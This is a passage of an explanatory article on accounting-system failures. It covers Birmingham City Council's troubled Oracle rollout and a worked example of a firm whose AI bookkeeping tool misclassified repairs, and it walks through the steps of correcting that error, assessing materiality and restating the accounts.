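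Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026) adds that, according to the external auditor, nobody had tested four core parts of the system before launch, including the main ledger and bank reconciliation. The council later signed certificates that the installers' work was complete, without a proper check and despite many known problems. This harmed the council, because one installer produced the certificates when the council challenged its work.

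The council was also unable to detect fraud for 18 months, according to Data Center Dynamics. That doesn't mean fraud took place, but it would be hard to prove that none did.

*Birmingham City Council's IT chaos as costs soar to £109m* reports that for more than two years the system could not produce reliable results or account for cash and income without a lot of manual work by the finance team. The council set aside £5.3m in its 2024/25 budget for temporary staff and cover. At the £35 an hour assumed for Aldwick, that would pay for about 80 people for a year. Schools Week's *Birmingham withdraws schools from £100m IT system* reports that head teachers waited months to learn their budgets, and that unpaid bills led to threats of bailiffs.

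The auditor, Grant Thornton, published its findings in February 2025. Local Government Lawyer quotes the auditor's conclusion that the project contributed to "a breakdown of financial control" that lasted from 2022/23 into 2024/25. At that point the council still could not produce accurate accounts, according to BBC News' *Council's IT system-fix to cost £90m, report says*. The council had effectively declared itself bankrupt in September 2023, partly because of the system but also because it faced large equal pay claims.

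Estimates of the cost differ because they include different things:

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £19.965m | The original budget |
| £131m | The budget after the council decided in 2024 to start again |
| £170m | A September 2025 projection that includes licences and running costs for the existing system |
| £144m | A January 2026 forecast of the programme's cost up to 2027/28 |
| £216.5m | An outside estimate of the wider damage by April 2026, including lost savings and weaker tax collection |

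Jacobs gives the first three figures, and the January forecast comes from Computer Weekly's *Birmingham Oracle project*. The largest figure comes from a report by Audit Reform Lab (2024), a group at the University of Sheffield. Grant Thornton (2024) called that report "significantly inaccurate and misleading" about the firm's role as auditor, but this complaint does not rebut the cost estimate.

The council tested its replacement for the reconciliation tool more carefully. In September 2025 the new product passed 73.3% of its tests and still had ten critical issues. The council delayed the launch because it required a 95% pass rate and no severe defects. In January 2026 Grant Thornton warned councillors about the data for the rebuilt Oracle system, because the finance team lacked a well-established process for making sure the data was ready to move. A company that replaces a faulty AI has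 the same problem, since the new system will start from the balances the old one left.

Novaknown reports that the rebuilt system went live in August 2026 without any "showstopper" faults, and that the two attempts have cost £128.1m. Both claims come from papers by the council's programme director, via a press report, so they need independent confirmation.

Birmingham City Council is making progress on its accounts again. Its *Financial Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2026) records that the audit committee approved that year's accounts on 25 February 2026, after the audit led to amendments, and that the auditor issued an opinion. The approval came two days before the legal deadline for English councils. The page does not specify whether the opinion was clean, and an auditor who runs out of time before that deadline can issue a disclaimer. The council's *Financial Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) shows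 that the next year's draft went to the auditor on 30 June.

### From stopping the AI to redoing its work

Suppose Aldwick's directors approve and publish the annual accounts in July. In October a warehouse manager, checking a list of assets for the insurers, asks why a gutter repair is on it. By then the AI has been making the same mistake for 11 months. The controller should not correct the gutter entry straight away, because hasty corrections can destroy evidence of what happened.

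1. **Stop posting.** If the fault seems honest and confined to building work, the controller can withdraw the AI's right to post those invoices and leave the rest running, since the team cannot keep up with every new invoice by hand. If someone may have manipulated the AI, the controller has to stop all automatic posting and hold payments anyway, and use the manual fallback.
2. **Preserve the logs.** An accountant copies the version log, the prompts, the access records and the original invoices to a place where neither the vendor nor anyone under suspicion can change them. The vendor may delete its logs automatically after a few months, so Aldwick should ask for them the same day.
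3. **Find the last trusted balance.** The version log points to the November update, so the balance at the end of October is the likely candidate. Accountants test it by checking October's small building jobs. If they find the same error there, they go back another month. After manipulation the log itself may be false, and they need bank and supplier statements to confirm the date.
4. **Identify the affected entries.** Since November the AI has recorded 1,100 small building jobs as improvements, and all of them are suspect even though some are right. The accountants should also check a random 300 of the other entries that the same version posted, in case the fault reaches further. They need to list later entries based on the wrong ones too, such as depreciation.
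5. **Re-perform them.** Accountants code the 1,100 jobs again from the original documents. At ten minutes each this takes 183 hours and costs about £6,400. They find that 990 were repairs, worth £4.95m.

Corrections should be new entries that refer to the old ones. If staff delete or overwrite the originals, nobody can later check what the AI did or how the team corrected it.

### Materiality, the auditor and restatement

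Next, the controller has to split the error between the accounts Aldwick has published and those it hasn't. The table assumes Aldwick spreads the cost of improvements over 25 years, starting the month after it records them.

| | Year to 31 March, published | April to September, unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs recorded as improvements | £2,250,000 | £2,700,000 |
| Depreciation wrongly charged on them | £15,000 | £67,500 |
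| Profit overstated, before tax | £2,235,000 | £2,632,500 |

The published profit is wrong by more than £2m, so the error is material. If the update had arrived in December instead, the error would have been £1.79m, which could still be material. The controller would have to add any other uncorrected errors, and £0.3m in the same direction would take the total past £2m. A smaller error could also be material if it hid a breach of the bank's loan conditions or earned a director a bonus.

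A controller who suspects that published figures are materially wrong should tell the auditor immediately, even if the team is still working out the amount. The auditor has to consider whether the opinion on those accounts can stand, and will want to see the logs and the re-performed entries. If a senior manager may be involved, a director with no connection to the matter should contact the auditor instead.

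Aldwick can correct the April to September figures in its own books, since it hasn't published them. It has published the earlier year's accounts, and because the error in them is material, FRS 102 requires it to restate that year's figures in its next accounts and explain the change in a note. The directors can also revise the published accounts and file them again, and the bank may want them to if it relied on the old ones. Aldwick will also have paid about £0.56m too much corporation tax for that year, because repairs reduce taxable profit immediately, so it should amend its tax return.

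Once an American listed company concludes that investors should no longer rely on its published accounts, it must announce this within four business days and then file corrected ones. If an error was immaterial in each past year but correcting it all at once would distort the current year, the company can usually correct the old figures when it next publishes them. Either kind of restatement can require the company to recover bonuses it paid executives over the previous three years on the basis of the wrong figures. Executives must repay the excess even if they did nothing wrong, so they have a personal reason to care how well the company monitors the AI.

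Finally, management assesses whether a material weakness existed. At Aldwick it almost certainly did, because the controls let a material error into the published accounts. Small building jobs needed no approval and were missing from the test set, and nobody compared the number of entries in each account from month to month. The weakness was probably already material in December, when the error was still under £1m. A listed American company that had reported its controls as effective in the meantime would have to reconsider that conclusion. Before reporting the weakness as fixed, it would also have to run the new checks long enough to show that they work, which for a monthly check means several closes.
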